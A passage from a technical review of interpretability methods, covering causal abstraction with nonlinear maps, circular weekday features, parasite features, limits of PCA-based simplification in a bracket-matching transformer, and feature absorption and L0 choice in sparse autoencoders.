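The Othello interventions test whether the model uses what a probe finds. A more ambitious approach, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses a variable in the algorithm, such as whether two names appear in a certain order, and looks for the matching part of the network's activations. An alignment map translates the activations into new coordinates, some of which should hold the variable. The researcher then copies the values of those coordinates from a run on one input into a run on another, translates the result back into activations, and checks whether the output changes as it would if the network implemented the algorithm. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which it does.

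Most researchers use linear maps, but the definition doesn't require them. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that unrestricted maps can perfectly align any network with any algorithm for the task it solves. They assume that the possible inputs can be listed, that no layer loses information about the input, that every layer can still lead to any output, and that the network gives the right answers and has room to match the algorithm's steps in order. Under those conditions, a perfect score is no evidence for one algorithm over another, because a map with enough freedom can do the computation that the researcher credits to the network.

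Their experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that can't do the task, which was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one internal variable, which recorded the order of the names. An eight-layer nonlinear map aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with a language model of 410 million parameters at every stage of training, and even before training began. The model only started to succeed at the task around step 3,000. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only in the fully trained model.

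The best argument for restricting probes and maps is that, without a restriction, accuracy could not distinguish a model that had learned the task from one with random weights. This doesn't show that linear is the right restriction, though. Sutter and colleagues find it suggestive that the linear score rises as the model learns, but they say they cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument. Testing on new names is another safeguard. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, a problem that a standard held-out set with familiar names had not exposed.

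### Features that need more than one direction

A limit on a probe's complexity can be too strict even for information that is linear in a broader sense. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, in calendar order. The circle lies in a plane within the activation space, so two weighted sums of the activations are enough to locate a day.

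One direction is not enough to represent days of the week arranged in a circle. On a perfect circle of radius 1, neighbouring days are about 51 degrees apart. Along a line through the centre and Monday, Monday sits at 1, Tuesday and Sunday both at 0.62, Wednesday and Saturday both at −0.22, and Thursday and Friday both at −0.90, so the seven days share four positions. Tilting the line can separate them, but the step from each day to the next then varies, whereas on the circle it is always the same rotation.

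Engels and colleagues count a feature as needing several dimensions only if no rotation and shift can split it into two statistically independent parts, or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude can be split in the first way and a list of dog breeds in the second, but the weekday circle cannot be split in either way. The researchers also changed the position on the circle while Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B worked on problems such as which day falls two days after Monday, and concluded that the models use the circle for this arithmetic.

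A probe with a separate weighted sum for each day could identify all seven days on a perfect circle. It would still leave out how the days relate, because it treats each day as its own direction, and this omission need not lower its accuracy. Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. Engels and colleagues argue that the penalty on active latents discourages an autoencoder from using two latents together to give a position on the circle. The autoencoder instead tends to learn many similar latents, each covering part of the circle, and the researchers had to group these to recover the whole circle.

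Engels and colleagues also thought that points between two days might represent times of day, because phrases about early and late hours moved the activations slightly towards the neighbouring day. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for this. In Llama 3.1 8B, clock times shifted a day's position by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it about as much. Moving the activations around the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted, while moving them out of the circle's plane changed it by an hour or two. In web text, the activations clustered around the seven days, with empty gaps between them.

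So the structure is simpler than a smooth circle but too complex for a single direction to capture fully. Gupta and colleagues describe it as seven separate states arranged in a ring, which takes two dimensions to draw.

### Linear methods in 2026

Linear probes remain a common default. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) uses them to test whether models encode how demanding a question is, on the grounds that success then reflects the activations rather than the probe's own abilities. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) gives the same reason but also tries nonlinear probes, which scored higher across its models and led to the same conclusions. When the two kinds of probe disagree, as they did on Othello, it is worth investigating why before choosing between them.

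Limiting a probe's complexity doesn't establish that the model uses the information, however. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) stresses that a probe's accuracy shows only that a property can be read from the activations. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an intervention with a linear map can give the wrong answer.

Sutter and colleagues trained a map to find a feature in Pythia-1b that should not exist, in which the gender of a sentence's subject decides whether the verb is singular or plural. The model correctly uses "is" after both "the man" and "the woman". Yet when they used the map to copy the supposed feature from a sentence about a woman into one about a man, plural verbs became more likely. The map had connected two unrelated directions, one that separates men from women and another that controls the verb. They call the result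 a parasite feature. They proved that a linear map can create one whenever two such directions exist and the groups of inputs are far enough apart, and that a similar result holds for pure rotations under stricter conditions.

It is implausible that gender controls verb number in English, but the same thing happened with a more plausible feature. A person adding 27 and 64 carries a one, and an interpretability benchmark had included the hypothesis that language models do the same. Searches limited to rotations had found no carry feature in Llama 3.1 8B. Letting the map also stretch two of the rotated dimensions was enough to find one, and copying in "no carry" from another sum could change the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers removed those two dimensions, accuracy on two-digit addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.1% on average.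 This is strong evidence against the carry feature but not proof, because a backup mechanism could have made up for the loss.

They also moved the activations to many points across the two dimensions and recorded the output at each. For ordinary subject–verb agreement, the activations for singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produce singular and plural verbs. For the carry feature, the activations for sums with and without a carry lay in a region where the answer didn't change, and the direction that separated them was perpendicular to the direction that changed the answer.

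## Low-dimensional summaries of a bracket-matching transformer

To train a probe, a researcher must first choose a property to look for. Another common approach starts from the activations alone and keeps only the few directions along which they vary most. The number of directions kept sets the limit on complexity. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, tested whether a model restricted to these directions still behaves like the original on unfamiliar inputs.

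### The task

The researchers trained small transformers, the type of network behind most current language models, on strings of balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to 10 deep. A closing bracket must match the type of the most recent unmatched opening bracket, so predicting it requires finding that opening bracket.

Counting depth makes this possible. The depth at any point is the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing ones. In "([]{}", the depth runs 1, 2, 1, 2, 1. The latest opening bracket at the current depth of 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket must be ")".

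A transformer needs only two layers to match brackets. The first can compute the depth at every position, and the second can use attention to find the latest unmatched bracket. In an attention layer, each position produces two vectors, a query and a key. The layer scores each earlier position by taking the dot product of its key with the current query, then turns the scores into weights that sum to one. Friedman and colleagues found that their trained networks worked roughly like this, with most of the second layer's weight on the latest unmatched bracket.

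They tested the networks on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their partners, using three kinds of string:

| Test set | What is new compared with training | Original model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Seen structures | The types of bracket, but not the pattern of opening and closing | 100% |
| Unseen structures | The pattern of opening and closing | Nearly 100% |
| Greater depth | Nesting up to 20 deep | About 75% |

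### Three ways to simplify attention

Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's attention and left the rest of the network alone. Their first method was singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds perpendicular directions and ranks them by how much of the vectors' total squared length lies along each. They collected the keys and queries from 1,000 training strings into a matrix X and projected every key and query onto the top k directions. The squared error on the sample is then

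‖X − Xₖ‖² = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

where Xₖ is the projected matrix and σᵢ is the singular value of direction i. No other choice of k directions gives a smaller error. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average vector, so it ranks directions by variance. Both methods measure distortion on the activations and ignore the model's output. They drop a direction with a small σᵢ even if the model depends on it.

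The researchers also tried clustering, which sorts keys and queries into groups and replaces each vector with its group's average. Their third simplification gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. Unlike SVD and clustering, it doesn't have to be fitted to a sample of data.

### How the simplified models differed

The model's keys and queries had 32 dimensions. A simplified model that kept only four of them matched nearly all of the original's predictions on structures seen in training. It often gave different answers on unseen structures, where the original was almost always right. Simplifying by clustering produced a similar gap between seen and unseen structures. A researcher who had tested only seen structures would have accepted the four-dimensional summary and expected the original model to fail on strings that it handles well.

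Plots of a few leading directions still helped the researchers recognise the algorithm, because they showed keys and queries arranged by depth. One of those directions separated odd depths from even ones. An even number of brackets always lies between an opening bracket and its partner, so knowing whether a depth is odd or even rules out many candidates. The simplified models kept this information but lost some precision about the exact depth. When they attended to the wrong position on shorter unseen structures, that position was usually an even number of places away from the right one. The eight-dimensional model also did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

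The limit on dimensions caused these errors, since keeping all 32 would have left the model unchanged. But which dimensions were dropped depended partly on the sample. It contained no string more than 10 deep, so a direction that the model uses only at greater depths would have ranked low. Friedman and colleagues think that fitting the simplification to more varied data might close some of the gaps. That would not help with a feature that carries little variance in any sample.

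Simplifying the model's attention to a single position led to the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original on both seen and unseen structures, so testing on unseen structures would not have revealed the problem, but it was slightly more accurate at greater depth. At those depths, the original sometimes gave the correct bracket the most weight and still made the wrong prediction, apparently because too much weight went to other positions. The simplification removed that weight, along with the mistakes it caused.

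### Code completion

To try a more realistic task, Friedman and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to predict the next character in Java functions with brackets nested up to three deep. They then used SVD to simplify one attention head at a time. (Each layer has several heads, which work in parallel.) They counted how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly.

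Agreement was lower on languages the models had not been trained on (JavaScript, PHP and Go) than on Java. There was no clear gap on more deeply nested Java, possibly because real code contains other clues to the next bracket.

The gaps were largest for words that already appeared in the function, such as variable names. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 cut agreement on these words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in an unseen language. The head appeared to be part of an induction mechanism, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it. Whitespace and Java keywords showed smaller gaps, perhaps because nearby characters are enough to predict them. These models were small, and simplifying several heads at once might produce larger gaps.

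### Easy features take up more variance

Friedman and colleagues suggest that their simplifications may have dropped features that matter but carry little variance. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, built networks in which this could be measured. Each network received 32 inputs, all 0 or 1, and had to output two features:

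easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

Here A, W, X, Y and Z are five of the inputs, and the other 27 are noise. The hard feature is 1 when an odd number of its four inputs are 1. The network learned both features perfectly. The researchers then measured how much of the variance in its last hidden layer each feature explained:

R² = 1 − E‖w·f(x) − φ(x)‖² / E‖φ(x)‖²

where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector with the average subtracted, f(x) is the feature's value, w is the best linear fit, and E is the average over inputs. In *Representation biases* (2025), Lampinen, Chan and colleagues put the easy feature's share at over 50% and the hard feature's at about 5%.

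The hard feature mattered just as much to the output. Shifting the activations along either feature's direction could flip the network's answer for that feature without changing its answer for the other, and the hard feature needed a smaller shift. A later layer can compensate for a weak signal by giving it a large weight.

Part of the imbalance arose because the network learned the easy feature first. Training it on the hard feature first narrowed the gap. There are also several ways to compute a hard feature, which can spread its variance over more directions. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first and counted the variance from every combination of its four inputs, the gap disappeared. Features present in 10% of the training examples also explained less variance than equally difficult ones present in 50%, although the network had learned both perfectly. Keeping only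 high-variance directions can therefore remove rare features, much as a penalty on the number of rules removes rare exceptions.

### What this does to common analyses

When the researchers kept only the top two principal components, the network still identified the easy feature perfectly, but its accuracy on the hard feature was no better than chance until they kept at least four. A plot of the top two components showed two neat clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and no sign that the network was computing anything else.

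Regression has a similar problem. Researchers often predict a network's activations from a list of features, or from the activations of another network or a brain, and judge the fit by the variance explained. With the shares above, leaving out the hard feature would lower that score by only about 0.05.

Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by measuring how far apart each one places every pair of inputs, then correlating the two sets of distances. If one feature has ten times the variance of another, it contributes ten times as much to the average squared distance. Lampinen and colleagues found that a network computing both features looked very similar to one computing only the easy feature and very different from one computing only the hard feature. Some networks trained on the same hard features looked less like each other than like networks trained on easy features.

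These effects have exceptions. In some image networks, shape accounted for more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. In transformers trained to classify bracket strings, maximum nesting depth, one of the more complex features, accounted for the most variance in the encoder, which processes the input. So difficulty alone doesn't predict what the top components will miss. Lampinen and colleagues offer their result only as a possible explanation for the gaps in the bracket experiment.

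They also argue that high-variance features are worth finding because the network uses them. In one test, new classifiers trained on the network's activations relied more on the easy feature when both features strongly predicted the label. *Beyond the Rosetta Stone* (2025) proposes a similar effect in language models, where a text's language can dominate the activations and stop a model from recalling a fact it learned in another language.

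Treating all directions equally is a poor solution because many carry only noise. In the network with two outputs, only two dimensions of the last hidden layer affect the network's behaviour. *No Universal Winner in Model Selection* (2025) tested whitening, which rescales features to have equal variance and removes the correlations between them. Whitening made RSA less accurate in all three kinds of simulated data and made no difference to regression. Ablations and other interventions give stronger evidence, but Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers often use PCA or regression to decide where to intervene.

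### Does similarity imply a shared mechanism?

One response is that RSA was never meant to answer this question. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) notes that RSA and related measures compare what a simple linear readout could extract from two systems, and that their inventors did not intend them to show a shared mechanism. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) studied networks simple enough to analyse exactly. It found that RSA reliably tracks what a network computes only when other constraints force the network to use a unique pattern of similarities. Without such constraints, the RSA score could drift unpredictably while the network's function stayed the same.

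Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, are more optimistic. They argue that hard tasks leave networks little room to differ. In their main theorem, linear maps match two networks exactly at two neighbouring layers. The individual units that the task uses must then match as well, and the share of matching units is at least

m / d

where m is the smallest number of units the task requires in that layer and d is the number the layer has. The guarantee is strong for a network with few spare units and weak for one much wider than its task needs. The exact match is also important. A linear map that explains 95% of the variance could still miss the whole of a hard feature that accounts for 5%. Yamins and Nayebi also prove versions for approximate matches, in which the guarantee depends on the size of the error.

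### Larger models

Variance is a poor guide to importance in some larger models too, though not always because of easy features. Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, studied six language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In the final layer of GPT-2, two of the 768 directions carry 90% of the variance. Removing the variation along both, while keeping their average values, did no harm. Keeping only the top 32 directions, which hold about 99% of the variance, raised perplexity, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, from 29 to 269. Salfati (2026), in *Variance Is Not Importance*, reports that keeping even 99.9% of the variance in GPT-2's middle layers roughly tripled perplexity.

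Quemy thinks the top directions in GPT-2 reflect massive activations, which are a few coordinates with huge, nearly constant values, so these directions are probably not easy features. The model needs the constant part but not the small variation around it. Quemy attributes the location of these high-variance directions to a model's architecture, and found none in the 70-million-parameter version of Pythia. But *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a single direction holds over 90% of the variance in five of the twelve layers of the 160-million-parameter version, compared with under 5% in untrained copies. Architecture therefore can't be the whole explanation.

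In the final layers of Pythia and the Qwen models, where variance was more spread out, the high-variance directions were roughly the ones that affected the output. Even so, all six models needed 70–90% of their dimensions to keep perplexity within 5% of normal. In GPT-2, about a third of tokens needed only eight dimensions, while 39% needed more than 128, and rare tokens were much more likely to need the larger number. A summary that works on common words can therefore fail on rare ones, as the bracket summary failed on unfamiliar structures.

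Milder compression can work well. G S, Prakash and Ravindran (2025), in *AQUA*, applied SVD to the keys and queries of Llama-3.1-8B and dropped a quarter of the dimensions, which reduced accuracy by less than 1% on average. Directions fitted to English text also preserved the length of keys and queries in another language about as well as in English, though this comparison didn't measure the model's predictions. The method also kept far more dimensions than the bracket model's four, and chose them separately for each query.

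Researchers can instead select directions by their effect on the output. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes patterns in Claude, the company's language model, that make it more likely to produce particular words later. These patterns account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When researchers removed them, Claude still wrote fluently, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to near zero. A summary based on variance could easily have left them out. However, according to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the basic version of this method finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and many important concepts take more than one.

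## A sparse autoencoder latent for "starts with S" that misses the word "short"

A summary based on principal components uses the same few directions for every input. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) picks a few directions out of thousands for each input, so even a rare concept can have its own. Researchers hope that each direction, or latent, will match one of the model's features. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found latents that seemed to match a feature but failed to activate on some of the words they should cover. They traced these failures to the penalty on active latents.

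### The autoencoder and its loss

An SAE's encoder turns an activation vector a into a list of latent activations f, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = W_dec f + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each latent is either off or has a positive activation. Each column of W_dec is one latent's direction. The rebuilt vector â is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by its latent's activation, plus a fixed offset b_dec. Training minimises the average of

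‖a − â‖² + λ Σᵢ |fᵢ|

The first term is the distortion, and the second, the L1 loss, is the complexity penalty. L0, the number of active latents, would measure complexity more directly, but training works by small adjustments to the weights, most of which leave a count unchanged. The L1 loss adds up the activations instead, which also pushes weak ones to zero. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) note that the standard design keeps the decoder's directions at a fixed length. Otherwise, an SAE could lower the penalty by halving its activations and doubling the length of its directions.

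Newer designs control L0 more directly. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations on each input, and a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of k per input across a batch. A JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its activation is below that threshold.

### Finding the missing S

Chanin and colleagues studied spelling because they could determine the right answer for every token. They gave Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, prompts that listed words with their first letters and ended with a word whose first letter the model had to supply. For each letter, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations at that last word. They looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs. None of the SAEs had latents that identified first letters as well as the probes did.

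One of these SAEs, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, works on activations from layer 3. Its latent 6510 activates on most tokens that begin with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't activate on "short", although the probe detects the initial S and the model can spell the word. Latent 1085 activates instead, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

To find out which latent carried the information about the S, Chanin and colleagues ablated latents one at a time. They measured the model's raw score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in so that the ablation was the only change to the model. On "short", setting latent 1085 to zero changed this difference by more than 6, while ablating any other latent changed it by well under 0.5.

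Latent 1085 might have mattered for some other reason, such as the word's meaning. The researchers therefore removed the part of its direction that lies along the probe:

d′ = d − (d · p) p

where d is the latent's direction and p is the probe's, with length 1. When they ablated only what was left, the effect disappeared, so the S component was responsible. This component is small. The cosine similarity between latent 1085 and the probe (1 for parallel directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) is 0.12, about a fifth of the figure for latent 6510. But latent 1085 activates about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

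The exception for "short" exists only in the SAE's account of the model, not in the model itself. Because the inputs that activate latent 6510 most strongly all begin with S, a person who looked at them would see no sign of the exception. Chanin and colleagues worry that a latent that appears to track bias or deception could have the same kind of gap.

### Why no positive penalty favours the correct code

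"Starts with S" is a parent feature of "short", because every input with the second also has the first. In the researchers' toy model, the parent is active on 25% of inputs and the child on 5%, always together with the parent. Each feature is a direction of length 1, and the two are perpendicular. An SAE with two latents can represent them in at least two ways:

| Input | Share of inputs | Correct code | Absorbed code |
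|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | No latent | No latent |
| Parent only | 20% | Parent latent at 1 | Parent latent at 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | Parent latent at 1, child latent at 1 | Combined latent at √2 |

The combined latent's direction is (parent + child)/√2, which has length 1, so an activation of √2 rebuilds the input exactly. The expected costs are:

- correct code: L0 = L1 = 0.20 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.30
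- absorbed code: L0 = 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25, and L1 = 0.20 + 0.05 × √2 ≈ 0.27

Chanin and colleagues' own proof lets the combined direction grow to length √2, which brings the L1 cost down to 0.25 as well.

Neither code has any reconstruction error, so only the penalty separates them. The correct code's penalty is higher by 0.05λ under L0 and by about 0.03λ under L1, so the other code has the lower loss at any positive λ, and the two tie at λ = 0. Reducing λ can restore an omitted rare exception, but here it only weakens the pressure towards absorption and may not remove it.

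The researchers first trained SAEs on four toy features that occurred independently, and each feature got its own latent. When they changed one feature so that it occurred only when another did, the SAE learned the absorbed code for that pair and still represented the other two features correctly. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no L1 loss, did the same on a larger toy model. It allows a fixed number of active latents per batch, so using one fewer on some inputs leaves more for others.

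Absorption can also be partial. If the parent's strength varies, the combined latent can't adjust the parent and child separately, so the parent latent makes a small correction. In one example, the parent latent activated at 0.22 on an input with both features and at 1.00 on one with the parent alone. When the child appeared without its parent in 5% of cases, the parent latent activated at 0.67 on inputs with both.

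Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use "absorption" for a different failure, in which one parent latent replaces several child latents that would otherwise be active together. With k active children, this saves λ(k − 1) in L0 penalty but adds a reconstruction error of α²k, where α is the size of the part unique to each child. The replacement therefore pays only when

λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

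The threshold is λ = 2 for two children with α = 1, but no λ is high enough for a single child. The child latents in this comparison already include the parent's direction, as latent 1085 does, so the code that Zhang and colleagues contrast with absorption is close to the one Chanin and colleagues call absorbed.

### How common the gaps are

To count absorbed tokens, Chanin and colleagues first identified the main latents for each letter. A letter can have more than one because of feature splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a general one. One SAE, for example, had separate latents for capital and lower-case L. They counted a further latent as a main one if adding it raised the F1 score by more than 0.03.

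They then took the tokens on which the probe found the letter but every main latent was off. They counted a token as absorbed if one latent's ablation effect was at least 1.0 larger than any other's and that latent had a cosine similarity with the probe above 0.025. The absorption rate is the number of absorbed tokens divided by the number on which the probe correctly found the letter.

They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and some they trained on two other small language models. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with a lower L0. These rates are probably underestimates because they exclude partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The measurement also can't cover the last third of Gemma's layers. By around layer 18, the model has moved the letter information to the position where it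 will answer, so ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

SAEBench, a set of tests for comparing SAEs, replaces the ablation with a measure of how much of the probe's direction each latent supplies. When the main latents supply less than the model's activation contains, the score for that token is

absorption score = A / (A + M)

where M is the amount from the main latents and A is the amount from the others. If the main latents supply one unit and the others three, the score is 0.75. This works at every layer and includes partial and shared absorption, but it doesn't test whether the model uses what the other latents supply. With the benchmark's settings, any other latent that supplies a positive amount counts, so some of the score may come from incidental overlap between directions.

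Karvonen and colleagues ran the benchmark on more than 200 SAEs of seven designs. Standard SAEs with an L1 loss had the worst absorption, and a higher L0 generally reduced it. Increasing the number of latents from about 4,000 to 65,000 made absorption worse in every design, though only slightly in the Matryoshka SAE. The same change generally improved reconstruction and made individual latents easier to describe, so a researcher who relied on those two measures would have chosen the larger SAEs, which had worse absorption.

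### Matryoshka autoencoders

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the reconstruction term rather than the penalty. Their SAE has to rebuild the activation several times, each time from a longer section of its list of latents:

loss = Σₘ ‖a − âₘ‖²

where âₘ uses only the first m latents. In their main experiment, m was 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and finally all 65,536. BatchTopK limited the number of active latents, and a small extra term, omitted here, helped to keep latents in use.

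The toy model shows why this helps. If the first level contains only the parent latent, an input with both features leaves a squared error of 1 at that level when the latent is active, because the child is missing, and 2 when it is off, because both features are missing. Absorption therefore adds 0.05 × 1 to the expected squared error. With an L0 penalty at both levels, it also reduces the expected penalty by 0.05λ at each, or 0.10λ in total, so the absorbed code now has a higher loss than the correct one for any λ below 0.5.

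On Gemma 2 2B, at an L0 of 40, the absorption rate was 0.05 for the Matryoshka SAE and 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. The Matryoshka SAE needed one latent per first letter on average, compared with three for the BatchTopK SAE. But the Matryoshka SAE explained 70% of the variance in the activations instead of 72%, and took about 50% longer to train. Karvonen and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs often lost their advantage on the benchmark when L0 was above 200.

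Matryoshka SAEs have their own distortion. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, point out that the first levels are in effect very narrow SAEs, with too few latents for all the features. They trained an SAE with a single latent on a parent and child feature with the same frequencies as before, 25% and 5%. The latent's direction was mostly the parent, but included a component of the child about a quarter as large. They call this mixture hedging, and it lowers the average squared error. A stronger L1 penalty didn't remove it, because the child never appears without the parent and so doesn't make the latent activate more often.

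They attribute hedging to the reconstruction loss and absorption to the sparsity penalty. Hedging still depends on a complexity limit, but the limit is on the total number of latents, not the number active at once. Making an SAE narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging. As a compromise, they multiplied each level's loss by a weight. In one toy model, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level made the two errors nearly cancel. They also showed that one weight per level cannot always do this, because different features may need different weights.

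Some of the evidence for Matryoshka SAEs has since weakened. They had done well on two SAEBench tests that ablate some latents and check whether this removes one concept while leaving others intact. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that when the tests ablated 500 latents, scores on both fell as SAEs trained, and recommended against using either test. It didn't examine the absorption score. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides better evidence for Matryoshka SAEs. It uses artificial activations built from 16,384 known features, most of them arranged in parent–child trees. Of five SAE designs, Matryoshka SAEs had the latents that best matched the true features, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. No design recovered the features perfectly.

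Later designs try to improve on this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Martin-Linares and Ling, 2026) addresses the problem that Matryoshka latents can still be redundant and differ between training runs. Martin-Linares and Ling retrained an SAE seven times, each time keeping the latents that mattered most to the model's next-word predictions, and ended with a reusable core of 197 latents. SAEs trained around that core scored better on several SAEBench metrics. *Tree SAE* (2026) organises latents in a tree and uses the first-letter task to check for absorption.

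### What training actually reaches

The toy calculation shows which of two codes has the lower loss, but training may not end at either. Training starts from random weights and makes small changes that reduce the loss, and it can settle far from the best solution. The encoder further limits the result because it has to choose the active latents in one step, with a matrix multiplication and a ReLU, whereas an exact method could search for the code with the lowest loss for each input.

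Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, tested which solutions SAEs learn on a larger artificial problem, with data built from 256 known features in 64 dimensions. Plascencia varied the share of features in parent–child pairs, the L1 penalty and the number of latents, and trained 20 SAEs from different random weights in each of ten settings. An SAE counted as recovering the features if each one had its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. A latent counted as a merge if it closely matched a mixture of two features but was not close to either one. The combined latent of the absorbed code would count as a merge.

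None of the 200 SAEs recovered all the features, and none contained a merge. Only 215 of the 51,200 possible matches between a feature and a latent met the standard for recovery. The SAEs rebuilt their inputs almost perfectly, but the share of latents they used was 10 to 28 times the share of features that were active. In the setting where every feature belonged to a parent–child pair, about four features were active on an average input, while the SAE used about 115 latents. An SAE with more active latents than the space has dimensions can rebuild its inputs well from directions that match no true feature. Plascencia calls this outcome the diffuse phase.

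The result was stable. In the best-aligned setting with 256 latents, doubling the length of training raised the median similarity between a feature and its closest latent only from 0.727 to 0.729. Another 3,300 SAEs, trained across 165 settings with the standard small random batches, also produced no recoveries and no merges, though a third of them had only 128 latents and so could not have recovered all 256 features. A weaker penalty did not solve the problem either. With half the pairs nested and 256 latents, similarity was highest at λ = 0.003 and lower at both larger and smaller values.

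This is evidence against assuming that a trained SAE will learn the code its objective scores best. It is weaker evidence about absorption, because one of the ten settings had no parent–child pairs and its 20 SAEs also failed to recover the features, so nesting can't have prevented recovery there. Plascencia also cautions that training may have reached the lowest value of its own loss. The proof that merging is optimal covers two features and an exact search for codes, while the experiment used 256 features, a one-step encoder and a finite sample. Any of these differences, or the path that training took, could have affected the result.

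On easier problems, training does get close to what the theory predicts. Chanin and colleagues' toy SAE, with four features in 50 dimensions, learned the absorbed code. Zhang and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on small artificial families of features, and in 12 of 16 settings the switch to a parent latent happened within one step of the predicted limit on active latents. Plascencia's features are much more crowded. Two random directions in D dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√D, which is 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.036 in the 768 dimensions of SynthSAEBench.

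Latent 6510 misses "short" but tracks whether a word starts with S for most words, so its Gemma SAE isn't in the diffuse phase for first letters. In Plascencia's SAEs, few latents match any feature well enough to have a recognisable gap. A Matryoshka loss might have little to fix in those SAEs, and Plascencia leaves that test to future work.

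## Sparse autoencoders allowed too few active latents

The SAE that misses "short" has an L0 of 59. Most researchers treat L0 as a free choice between shorter explanations (lower L0) and better reconstruction (higher L0). Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value, the number of features the model itself has active on an average input. They call this the true L0. When an SAE's L0 is lower than this, training changes what the remaining latents represent, rather than just dropping the weakest features and representing the rest correctly.

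### Five features and an L0 of 1.8

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built artificial activations from five features so that they would know the right answer in advance. The features had perpendicular directions and were each active on 40% of inputs, so the true L0 was 2. One feature, f₀, had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were unrelated to each other. The researchers used BatchTopK SAEs, whose limit on active latents is an average and can therefore be a fraction.

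With an L0 of 2, the SAE learned all five features. For an L0 of 1.8, the researchers started training from the correct solution, so that a bad starting point couldn't explain a failure. Training still moved the SAE away from that solution. The latents for the other four features each gained a component of f₀, but not of one another's features. When f₀ tended to be absent while the others were present, the same four latents gained a negative component of f₀. When the features were uncorrelated, the latents didn't mix them. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents were so distorted that they hardly resembled the features.

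Negative mixing could be common in language models, because most pairs of concepts rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative component of "Harry Potter". Mixing also affects steering, in which a researcher adds a latent's direction to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Steering with a mixed latent changes several features at once, and the negative of a feature may not correspond to any concept.

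### Why mixing reduces the error

A larger toy model had 50 correlated features and a true L0 of 11. The SAE learned every feature at an L0 of 11, but at an L0 of 5 every latent was a mixture of features, and the latents for frequent features were the worst. When the researchers limited the correct dictionary to five active latents as well, its mean squared error on 100,000 inputs was 4.88, compared with 2.73 for the mixed one. Since both had the same L0, training produced the mixed latents purely because they gave better reconstruction.

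Suppose latents i and j match two features of strength 1, and the limit sometimes turns latent j off when both features are present. Tilting latent i slightly towards feature j gives

lᵢ(ε) = (fᵢ + ε fⱼ) / √(1 + ε²)

With ε = 0.1, the squared error falls from 1 to 0.80 on inputs where both features are present but latent j is off. It rises from 0 to 0.01 where feature i occurs without feature j, and from 0 to 0.02 where both latents are active. The decrease is roughly proportional to ε and the increases to ε², so a small enough tilt always reduces the average error.

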